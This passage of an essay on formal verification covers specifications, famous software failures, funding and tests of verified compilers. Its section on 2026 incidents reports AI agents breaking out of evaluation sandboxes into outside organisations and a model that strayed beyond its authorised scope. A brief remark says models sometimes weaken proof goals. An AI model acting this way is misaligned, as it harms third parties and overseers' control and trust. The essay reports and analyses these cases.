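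Someone still has to define "unchanged". Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because each 1 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. A fast server adds numbers in whatever order suits the hardware. The specification can fix the order, which rules out some optimisations, or it can allow a tolerance. Donaldson could not verify graphics compilers because the published language definition left precision loose, but the builders of a model server can choose their own tolerance.

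Robustness is the generic property of the neural-network world. For a network f that classifies images, a typical version is

if every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x, then f(x′) = f(x)

The formula for robustness is the same whether the images show cats or road signs, but a person has to choose ε, the largest change allowed. A network that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly robust, so robustness, like the absence of crashes, is worth having only in a system that someone has separately shown to be useful.

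For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers computed large tables of recommended turns for different positions and speeds. The tables took up a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to replace them. The tables can still serve as a specification, as Amazon's old engine did, because a verifier can compare the network's advice with them. Engineers can also write rules directly, such as one against ordering a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. Both kinds of specification were possible because aviation specialists had already modelled how aircraft move and decided which outcomes to avoid.

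"Causes no harm" has no source comparable to the C standard. The closest document is a set of rules that a developer publishes for its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The C standard is also prose, but when CompCert's developers turned it into mathematics, they could settle many doubts by looking at existing compilers and decades of programs. Two careful readers of a developer's rules may disagree about whether an answer on drug doses is harmful, and they have nothing similar to consult.

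Line 14 is the strongest reason for optimism, because "safe" was vague there too until engineers replaced it with conditions on data that the software could check. A company could similarly require that an AI agent that pays invoices never pay more than a set amount or pay an account outside an approved list. These are good specifications, and conventional software could enforce them.

These specifications work because the job is narrow. A metro train can move only along its track, so engineers have a realistic chance of listing the ways it could hurt somebody. A general assistant can answer questions about anything, and harm from an answer usually comes later, through what the reader does with it. Ruling out such harm would require a world model that includes the reader. The invoice rules would still let an agent pay a fraudulent bill from an approved supplier if the bill was small enough.

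### Letting AI draft the specification

One response to the shortage of specifications is to have AI write them and people review them. Microsoft already does this for SymCrypt, where agents help translate standards into Lean. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* argues that people can audit such a draft thoroughly because it follows the standard closely, passes the official tests, has supporting theorems and is much simpler than the code. Microsoft also generates web pages that show developers each theorem's assumptions and conclusions, so a cryptographer who doesn't read Lean can notice when a statement is too weak.

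Reviewers have a manageable amount to read. The core specifications take up 2,827 of the project's 237,160 lines of Lean, or about 1.2%. Reviewers also have to read the main theorem statements, but not the proofs, which the checker verifies. Ho and colleagues don't let agents change a specification while working on its proof, because models still sometimes try to weaken the goal.

The objection is that human review then becomes the weak point. Donaldson thinks that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI writes the proofs. He also disagrees with Anthony Hall's 1990 claim that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer, having found specifications harder to write than that. If AI makes both proofs and specifications easy to produce, reviewers will have many more specifications to read, and specification errors will account for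 a larger share of the remaining faults.

Amazon's experience supports the objection. Experts wrote its specification and tested it heavily, but the team still found seven mistakes in it when they ran the new engine beside the old one on live traffic. One of the mistakes, dropping milliseconds, had a sensible justification that a reviewer might well have accepted. Careful reading therefore wasn't enough, even for a small specification of a well-understood service.

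Most of Microsoft's reasons for confidence likewise depend on having something to compare the draft with. A reviewer can compare a draft of ML-KEM with NIST's text and run NIST's tests. A draft definition of "harmless" would have no such text or tests to check it against. AI drafting therefore looks most useful where a good source already exists and the obstacle is the work of formalising it.

A more ambitious idea is to learn the specification from examples, for instance by training a second model to score outcomes as people would. This would give a precise function even where no text exists. But the function would be a set of numbers produced by training, so nobody could review it line by line, and a proof would show only that one learned model satisfies another. People could test the scoring model against fresh human judgements, much as Amazon tested its specification against the old engine.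 But people often disagree when asked to judge harm, whereas the old engine gave a definite answer to every request.

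## Costly failures and the adoption of formal methods

Intel began proving its arithmetic circuits correct after an expensive mistake, but history only partly supports expecting the next such mistake to have the same effect in another industry. Several of the worst software failures on record led to no proofs, and where proofs did follow, somebody had usually been working on them before the failure.

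### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. The chip relied on a lookup table with missing entries. Intel said a faulty script had left out five. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuitry, found 16 missing entries, only five of which affect results, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the error, since Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong.

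Intel first dismissed the flaw as "an extremely minor technical problem". After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million. *JasperGold* (McLellan, 2019) quotes Bob Bentley of Intel, who recalled management's reaction as "Don't ever let this happen again" and said that formal approaches "suddenly gained a lot of traction".

Intel adopted formal methods quickly because they already existed. In *Chips with Confidence* (2016), O'Leary, an Intel engineer, says the company funded academic research on suitable methods in 1990–94. Intel set up its own research group in early 1995 and brought in Carl-Johan Seger, who had helped invent one of those methods. The group verified parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996, then verified the whole unit after another arithmetic bug turned up in that processor in 1997. Intel began using formal methods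 routinely on new designs in 1999, about five years after the original flaw.

O'Leary explains the method with a circuit that computes A × B + C. The circuit splits B into digits, multiplies A by each digit, and adds up the results:

B = d₀ + d₁·2ᵏ + d₂·2²ᵏ + …

A × B + C = A·d₀ + A·d₁·2ᵏ + A·d₂·2²ᵏ + … + C

An automatic tool simulates each stage with symbols in place of particular bits, which covers every input at once. Engineers then use a proof assistant to show that the stages together give A × B + C. They need both tools because the automatic one can't handle the whole calculation, and checking every bit by hand with the proof assistant would take far too long.

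Intel's experience also shows how much the use of proof depends on the specification. After the failure, the company applied this kind of proof to virtually all its arithmetic circuits but not to most other parts of its chips. It mostly checks those with automatic searches for bugs instead. O'Leary says engineers describe the intended behaviour of those parts in English, diagrams and tables. He also blames the effort of modelling a component's surroundings for limiting the use of formal methods.

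The cost doesn't have to fall on the company that adopts proof. In *Floating-point verification*, Harrison, another Intel engineer, lists similar work at AMD and IBM, which did not bear the cost of replacing the Pentiums. Seeing a competitor lose $475 million may have been enough to persuade them. Harrison also gives reasons why hardware companies took up proof that would have applied without the flaw, including that hardware is more modular than most software and that tools can automate more of the proofs.

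### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) puts the loss at $370 million.

Ariane 5's guidance software came from Ariane 4. A function that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold. The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down its computer. The backup computer ran identical software and had failed a moment earlier for the same reason.

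The engineers had known this kind of error was possible. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), describes an analysis that identified seven variables at risk. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification.

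The board asked for realistic testing, outside reviewers, and trajectory data in specifications. None of its fourteen recommendations called for formal proof. BTW Media reports that the European and French space agencies accepted all fourteen and drew up more than forty actions.

Monniaux and Miné (2014), in *Verification of Control System Software*, credit the explosion with reviving the aerospace industry's interest in formal methods. Researchers at INRIA, the French computing institute, were commissioned to build a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) to find errors of this kind. It may have helped that Gilles Kahn, a member of the board, came from INRIA. A start-up later sold a version of the analyser as PolySpace. Other French researchers then built Astrée, which can prove that control software contains no run-time errors such as overflows. It checked the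 flight-control code of the Airbus A380 in 14 hours without a false alarm. Astrée is tuned for programs like this one, which have no recursion, concurrency or dynamic memory allocation.

However, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, gives Airbus's own account of how it came to use formal methods. The company began transferring tools from research to its software teams in 2001. The first three tools proved properties of individual functions or calculated limits on running time and memory. Airbus was still validating Astrée for future use when the paper was written. The paper's introduction doesn't mention Ariane, but it describes verification as the heaviest task in developing avionics software, so Airbus had a reason to want better methods even without the Ariane explosion.

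It is also doubtful that a proof would have saved the rocket. A static analyser relies on assumptions about the program's inputs. Given Ariane 4's range of velocities, it could have correctly proved that the conversion was safe. Without those limits, it would have raised an alarm about a variable that the engineers had already considered and decided not to protect. Le Lann (1996) argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the real causes lay in the requirements and the system design. Supporters of Eiffel, a programming language that lets programmers write assumptions into the code as contracts, claimed that this practice would probably have prevented the loss. Garlington (1997) disputed this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. Colin O'Halloran, who served on the inquiry board, told Welcome to the Jungle that verification tools would help guard against such a failure but couldn't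 rule it out, because there would still be "cultural issues".

### The DAO and Heartbleed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 a thief took ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million, by making the program pay out again before it had recorded the previous payment. A specification could easily rule this out by requiring that no member withdraw more than their share.

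Two days later, a post by the Ethereum Foundation (2016) listed formal verification among the many remedies people had proposed for such programs, along with better programming languages and development tools. It also sorted the known bugs into types, which ranged from simple mistakes, such as a mistyped name, to weaknesses so subtle that people disagreed about whether they were bugs. Proof can help with the simple ones, but people have to agree that a behavior is a bug before they can write a specification that rules it out.

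On 1 September the project hired Yoichi Hirai as a formal verification engineer. In the announcement, *Dev Update* (Reitwiessner, 2016), Hirai argued that formal verification makes sense as a profession only in "a rare situation". The features he listed included a target that follows short, simple rules and carries a lot of value. He had already built verification tools for Ethereum in his spare time, so the theft probably did more to create the job than to create his interest in the work.

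Proof was a secondary response to the theft. The developers undid the theft by changing Ethereum itself on 20 July, as Gerard recounts in *The DAO*. Audits then became standard practice, whereas formal verification "began appearing in blockchain research", according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). The interest in formal methods also had causes besides The DAO. The slides of *Smart Contracts and Opportunities for Formal Methods* attribute it to a series of disasters in Ethereum's early years.

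Heartbleed, a bug in the web-security library OpenSSL, is even more loosely linked to the adoption of formal methods. OpenSSL did not check the length that a sender claimed for a message, so it could send back whatever lay next to the message in memory, including passwords and secret keys. The bug became public in April 2014. The Linux Foundation raised money for OpenSSL's neglected maintainers, and Google and the OpenBSD project started their own versions of the library. In 2015 Amazon released a much smaller library, s2n, and Galois later proved parts of it correct.

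But miTLS, the verified alternative to OpenSSL, had already appeared in 2013, and OpenSSL is still unverified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests this is because verifying OpenSSL would benefit everyone who uses it, but most of the cost would fall on its maintainers. Amazon, by contrast, could justify proofs for a library it controlled and used on a huge scale.

### Three failures that led to little proof

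The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Earlier models had hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software. One fault appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly, and another when a counter rolled over to zero. The manufacturer corrected the software and added independent hardware protection. In 2010, more than twenty years after the overdoses, the US Food and Drug Administration began an initiative on static analysers for the software in a different kind of device, infusion pumps. Monniaux and Miné describe the initiative as enforcing the use of these analysers.

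Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, and common estimates put Boeing's direct costs at around $20 billion. Boeing changed the function to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, pilots received new training, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. None of these changes required Boeing to prove its software correct. A proof of the original code might not have helped, because the function worked as its designers had specified.

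On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its software received 20 pieces of data but tried to read a 21st, past the end of the list. Existing tools can rule out this sort of error. CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs, tested more, and began releasing updates in stages. One of the new checks runs when engineers compile the program, so it gives a modest guarantee, but CrowdStrike did not announce a move to formal proof.

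### What set the failures apart

| Failure | Did the maker bear the cost? | Could people state the fault precisely? | Was a suitable method available? | Was it hard to patch? | Proof afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | Yes | Yes | Yes, in research | Yes | Routine for arithmetic |
| Ariane 5 | Yes, with public agencies | The overflow, yes; the wrong trajectory, only later | In development | Yes, once in flight | Static analysis |
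| The DAO | No, mainly investors | Yes | Early tools | Yes | Some, but mostly audits |
| Heartbleed | No, mainly users | Yes | For parts of the library | No, though many keys needed replacing | Some newer libraries |
| Therac-25 | In part | Some faults | Barely | Partly | None soon after |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Only after changing the requirement | For the code, not the requirement | Yes | No general move |
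| CrowdStrike | Mostly customers | Yes | Yes | No, though crashed machines needed manual repair | None announced |

No single column separates the failures that led to proof from those that didn't. Boeing lost far more than Intel, so a large bill isn't enough. CrowdStrike's fault was at least as easy to state as the Pentium's, and better tools existed for finding it. A rough calculation helps to explain why the conditions matter in combination. A company gains from a proof if

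p × c > v

where p is the probability that the proof prevents a serious fault, c is what the fault would cost the company, and v is the price of the proof. If a company bears the losses itself, and can't fix the product after selling it, c is large. A precise statement of the fault and a suitable method raise p above zero and keep v affordable.

Even a one-in-ten chance of preventing another $475 million loss would have justified Intel spending $47.5 million. O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis estimating that a similar flaw could by then cost $12 billion, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing it would have justified spending $120 million. CrowdStrike's customers bore much of the loss from its faulty update, and the company corrected the update in little more than an hour. Boeing's loss was enormous, but formal verification had little chance of preventing it, because the software would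 have been proved correct against the wrong requirement.

These seven failures are famous, and it's easy to find a pattern in them after the fact. Four yes-or-no conditions allow sixteen combinations, so seven cases can't show which conditions are necessary. The Intel comparison is better evidence because it involves one company and one failure. Proof spread much more where engineers could write the specification than where they couldn't.

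### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites.

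The companies responded with pauses and tighter controls rather than formal proofs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes halting some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stopping external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing riskier training for several weeks. Both companies promised to admit outside evaluators. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI later paused more of its training. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved a release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

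It is too early to conclude much from that. Intel took about five years to get from the Pentium flaw to routine use of proof, and less than three months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in. The conditions that led to adoption in the older cases are a more useful guide than how long adoption took.

Hugging Face and the other organisations suffered the break-ins, but the AI companies also lost training time and, in OpenAI's case, a product launch. Such pauses increase c, even without a lawsuit or a fine.

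The faults need to be considered separately. Engineers have methods for proving that conventional software meets a precise requirement such as "No program in this test may contact a machine outside it." "The agent stays within its authorised scope" is much harder to write down precisely, because people give agents instructions in ordinary language and expect them to understand what is off limits. Judging by the older record, verified containment therefore looks like a plausible response, and a proof about the agent's own behaviour looks much less plausible.

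Even containment has the same problem as Ariane. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations. A proof about the software that isolates an agent would assume a particular configuration, and wouldn't apply if somebody set the software up differently. Engineers would also have to verify the configuration, or build the system so that it can't start with an unsafe one.

AI companies also face less pressure to adopt formal methods because they can patch their systems. A company can change a test environment within days, and can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. This puts it much closer to CrowdStrike's position than to Intel's. The exception is a model whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall all the copies.

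### Pressure from AI that finds flaws

AI may also push companies towards proof even if their own AI never misbehaves. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, so its owners have to expect more attacks. Metz reports in the New York Times that the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use Lean to verify the world's software. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the companies want AI to do it in hours or days.

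This changes the calculation for software that used to be easy to patch. Suppose, using invented numbers, an owner takes ten days to write and test a fix and another sixty to install it everywhere. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the total falls only from seventy days to sixty-one. If attackers now need a week to find and exploit a flaw instead of a year, the owner is too late with or without AI. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that operators of critical infrastructure can be extremely reluctant to install even critical security patches, because they can't tolerate interruptions. They would have to install verified software too, but one replacement could remove a whole class of flaws.

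Many of the relevant flaws also violate generic properties, such as the absence of crashes. The same article attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list. Both Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike crash involved errors of this type.

But instead of proving a program correct, an owner could rewrite it in a language that prevents most memory errors, or have AI find and fix the flaws before release. Either could reduce p × c, and with it the amount a proof would save. The owners of shared software such as OpenSSL would still be paying mostly for other people's benefit, although cheaper proofs would lower that expense.

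Somebody must still write the specification, as Metz points out, and that is the part of the work that held Intel back outside arithmetic. Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people start using an application. So this route will probably lead first to proofs that software is free of particular kinds of error, and to fuller proofs in areas with published standards, such as cryptography.

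## Who paid for the landmark projects

Governments or public bodies paid for much of the work behind three of the five landmark projects: seL4, CompCert and Line 14. Intel and Amazon paid for their own proofs, but both built on methods researchers had spent years developing. Private investors are now putting large sums into AI that writes proofs, and they will want paying customers sooner than the earlier funders did.

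### US defence money and the first proof tools

In the 1960s people began to share computers through separate terminals. The US military wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without clearance could also use. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that no existing system could do this securely. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that the panel put the resulting losses at $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme. On those figures, ending the losses a month sooner would have paid for the research:

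$8 million ÷ $100 million per year = 0.08 years, or about 29 days

The panel was arguing for the research, so its estimate of the losses deserves some caution, and the $8 million didn't include the cost of replacing the Air Force's computers. The case still looked strong, but Air Force headquarters never fully backed it. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned the panel, pieced together money from the Air Force, the defence research agency ARPA and the computer maker Honeywell. He wanted to rebuild the Multics operating system around a security kernel, a small core that checks every access to data. Some senior Air Force people thought industry would deal with the problem if it was worth dealing with. By 1976 the funding had collapsed, and the new system was still in early design.

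Other defence money supported the field. The National Security Agency (NSA) paid SRI, a Californian research institute, to work on a "Provably Secure Operating System". By the late 1970s ARPA was paying all or part of the cost of at least four other secure systems. Lipner notes that research contractors built all four, and that researchers hadn't yet tackled how to get such work into commercial products.

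The money produced tools and people trained to use them. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, some automated theorem provers became advanced enough for US export rules to class them as auxiliary military equipment. Schell had worked on Multics as a doctoral student, and in 1981 he became deputy director of the NSA centre that evaluated secure computers. A company has less reason to pay for such groundwork, because competitors can read the published research and hire the people it trained.

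### The Orange Book and Digital's cancelled kernel

In the late 1970s the Department of Defense decided that, instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would publish criteria and evaluate products that ordinary computer makers developed at their own expense. Lipner says manufacturers disliked this less than having to build to government specifications.

The criteria, known as the Orange Book, effectively took their final form in 1983 and defined seven classes of security. The top class, A1, was called "verified design". According to the online guide *The Orange Book*, it required a formal top-level specification, which is a mathematical description of what the system's security core does. Developers then had to show that this design obeyed a security policy, for example that a user cleared for secret files could not read top-secret ones. A1 didn't require a proof about the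 code, so it required less than the seL4 team later achieved. NIST's catalogue entry (1985, since expanded) also lists a 1989 companion volume of guidelines for verification tools.

Digital Equipment, then one of the world's largest computer makers, set out to build an A1 system. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that made a single Digital VAX computer behave like several separate machines. Each could run one of the company's standard operating systems, so customers could keep their existing applications. This avoided the problem that later held back miTLS, whose users would have had to rewrite their software.

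Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 without selling it. An A1 rating would have shown government buyers that the product was secure, but it didn't oblige them to buy it, and they could choose a product in a lower class that required no formal proof. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that the way the market worked undercut high-assurance systems in general. By 1990 customers were also connecting their computers to networks, and Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the criteria were explicitly about standalone computers.

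One cancelled product is not enough evidence that purchase rules never work. Honeywell's SCOMP, one of the four systems ARPA had supported, did earn an A1 rating. But Lipner, who had run Digital's secure-systems group, writes that the government and manufacturers invested heavily in the evaluation scheme, then largely abandoned both the scheme and the security model behind it.

### Public money in France and Australia

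RATP, the public company that runs the Paris Métro, ordered a driverless line from a private supplier, Matra Transport. Matra had a customer before it wrote the software, whereas under the Orange Book, Digital had to develop its kernel and hope that customers would follow. RATP could also judge what it was buying, because it had engineers who knew the B method from earlier work.

CompCert depended on a longer public investment. Its developers worked at INRIA, the French public computing institute, where researchers had been developing the proof assistant now called Rocq since the 1980s. The state had paid for about twenty years of work on the proof assistant before anyone used it to verify a realistic compiler. The French national research agency supported CompCert itself from 2005. AbsInt, a German company, now sells commercial licences for CompCert.

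Australia paid for the original seL4 proof through NICTA, a research institute that the federal government set up in 2002. The team finished the proof in 2009. The government later stopped funding NICTA, which became part of the national science agency, CSIRO, and in 2021 CSIRO dropped the seL4 group. Public funders supported the work until the kernel was verified but didn't commit to maintaining and extending it, which helps explain why verification of the multicore version stalled for lack of money.

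US defence money filled part of the gap. DARPA, as ARPA is now called, used seL4 in its HACMS programme on secure vehicles. Through its later PROVERS programme, announced in 2023, DARPA is again paying for tools and training, this time to let engineers who are not proof specialists write proofs and repair them when the code changes. Proofcraft, a company founded by seL4 veterans, is taking part.

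However, public money also paid for projects that had much less impact. Donaldson lists European Union and British research grants among the support for his work, which includes GPUVerify. So government funding of most of the famous successes mainly shows that few others would pay for such long and uncertain work, not that a publicly funded project is likely to succeed.

### What industry paid for itself

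Intel and Amazon were unusual because they received most of the benefit from the proofs they paid for. Intel made the chips, and Amazon ran the authorization engine for its own customers. Neither had to persuade a buyer to value a proof. Even Intel's proofs drew on academic research it had funded before the Pentium flaw.

Amazon has since paid for other verified software, including SampCert, which developers of Lean described in a June 2026 talk. Amazon's data-sharing service adds random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals, and SampCert generates that noise. More than 12,000 lines of Lean proofs support it. For one kind of noise, it also runs more than twice as fast as a widely used alternative, so Amazon's customers benefit even if they don't care about the proofs.

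Lean's history suggests that long-term funding doesn't have to be public. Leonardo de Moura worked at Microsoft when he created Z3, a leading SMT solver, and when he started Lean in 2013. Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of bugs, but its proofs about whole programs were too brittle. He meant Lean to combine that kind of automation with interactive proof, and Microsoft, a rich company with a research laboratory, could afford to wait for it. The Lean FRO, a nonprofit, has led development since August 2023 and now employs 20 engineers.

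### ARIA changes direction

Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, according to the programme's funding page. The programme began in mid-2024, has already changed direction once, and will finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan, published in early 2024, was partly about controlling advanced AI. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's output through only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA had hoped to demonstrate this in safety-critical industries and then build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

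ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning part. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the main grant, which would have run from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who ran the programme at the time, said that frontier AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to fund, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof.

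Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that international agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely to arrive in time. Neither reason shows that gatekeepers can't work. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its funder had set out to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems, but decided it could do more good by helping AI verify ordinary software.

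### The 2026 cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for such software. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, describes three to six "blue teams", each funded with about £2.5–3.5 million, and an independent "red team" funded with £2–3 million to attack what they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and prove a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

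A large part of the money may go on computing. The first teams have room for about seven cycles between September 2026 and November 2027, allowing for breaks, and ARIA expects each team to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for compute:

7 × £200,000 = £1.4 million

That is roughly half of a typical grant, for a team of two to four people. Older public funding mostly paid for years of specialists' time, and the people it trained could go on to do more proofs. This programme will train fewer people per pound, although ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

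ARIA has tried to avoid funding products that nobody uses. It rejects proposals with no plausible route to deployment, and it offers to introduce teams to operators of critical infrastructure. If a team takes no steps towards deployment or sale within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release its software openly. This gives teams a reason to look for customers, but it doesn't guarantee an order like RATP's.

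ARIA justifies the call partly by the size of the losses, much as the Anderson panel did. It estimates that 30–40% of the multi-trillion-pound annual cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on the software itself, rather than from tricks such as phishing. A robust defence would therefore be worth at least about a trillion pounds a year. But those losses are spread over millions of organisations, which have as little reason as OpenSSL's users to pay for the proofs themselves. The total loss is therefore a good argument for public funding, even though it is a poor predictor of how much verification anyone will buy.

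By September ARIA had opened the call to further applications, which it would review quarterly, but had not yet announced the first winners. Donaldson has said that his Keystone project is one recipient.

### Signal Shot and private investors

Signal Shot is an attempt to verify the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal and the program that implements it. Signal is working with the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is led by the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Why Lean?*, a talk given before the launch, de Moura (2026) said the plan was for a tool called Aeneas to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and for AI to help prove the translated code correct.

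Nonprofits are therefore taking on the kind of shared software that commercial users have been slow to pay for. They first have to improve the tools, which few customers would pay for directly. Lean's developers say that verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without a new framework for handling thousands of small proof tasks. In preliminary tests, one verifier built on Lean went from being about three times slower than Dafny to being faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

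Private investors are betting on a much larger market. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that &Truth has raised $70 million and Harmonic $295 million. The Harmonic figure matches the sum of the company's three announced rounds of $75 million, $100 million and $120 million. Axiom announced a first round of $64 million in 2025. These sums total about $430 million, more than five times the roughly $80 million for ARIA's whole programme.

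That comparison overstates how much is going into verified software, because Harmonic and Axiom began with AI for mathematics. Harmonic has since extended its proof-writing agent, Aristotle, to C programs and to Verilog, a language for designing chips. Inc. Russia reports that chip makers, including Nvidia, are testing Aristotle. Chip makers seem the most promising early customers, since they already buy verification tools. Inc. Russia also reports that large technology companies remain cautious about formal verification because it is slow and expensive.

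The start-ups have two advantages that Digital lacked. AI could make each proof far cheaper, and AI-assisted attacks could make customers want proofs more. But the start-ups have less time than the older public projects had. If sales are slow, investors may decide that mathematics or ordinary coding tools are a better business.

### Which targets receive the money

Most of this money pays for verifying ordinary software, whether people or AI wrote it. Signal Shot concerns an existing messaging program. The start-ups want to verify whatever code their customers have, and companies that generate a lot of code with AI are obvious customers. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a verified firewall, which controls which traffic can enter a network.

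ARIA's cybersecurity call also covers the conventional software around a model. It invites proposals to protect a model's weights, keep customers' data separate and stop attackers from altering outputs. Keystone falls into this category.

Proofs about learned models get much less funding. ARIA's clearest support for them is in the theoretical part of the programme, for which *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects. Only two of the titles mention neural networks or machine learning, one on a logical foundation for verified machine learning and one on faster calculations for verifying neural networks. Another two concern the certification of AI agents and the theory of learning. Titles are a crude measure, because some of the more general mathematics could also apply to neural networks. Even if all four projects were entirely about learned models, they would make up less than a fifth of the list,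 which covers only one part of the programme.

The learned systems that ARIA does hope to verify also perform narrow tasks. Ammann's example is a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. The programme's proposed specifications include limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Engineers might be able to calculate that probability for a grid if they had a good enough model of it.

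Where the money went is only weak evidence about what is possible. Dalrymple chose software partly because it produces results quickly and he expected AI to change society soon. A funder with more time might choose differently, as the French state did when it supported a proof assistant for two decades before CompCert.

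## Tests of verified systems and the faults they found

The most direct evidence of how much a proof improves a product's reliability comes from researchers who tried to break finished verified systems. Most of the numbers come from two studies, one on compilers and one on distributed systems. In both, nearly all the faults lay outside what the proofs covered.

### Random programs against C compilers

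*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Several compilers compiled the same program, and if one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The method needs programs with only one correct result, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

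The team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert had bugs too, but in different places from the other compilers. Six wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which reads the C program and was unverified at the time. One of them affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert's code returned false.

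Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of an offset. One type of instruction stores the offset in 16 bits, so it can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. The proof allowed the instruction, but the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it. CompCert also crashed in a handful of cases.

The team found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, but found bugs there in every other compiler it tested. This was a demanding test, because the team had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs and spent about six years of processor time on CompCert. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the test didn't cover those features.

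CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. By early 2011 Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in the development version.

### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that its protocol keeps the copies consistent. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code, running it with network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

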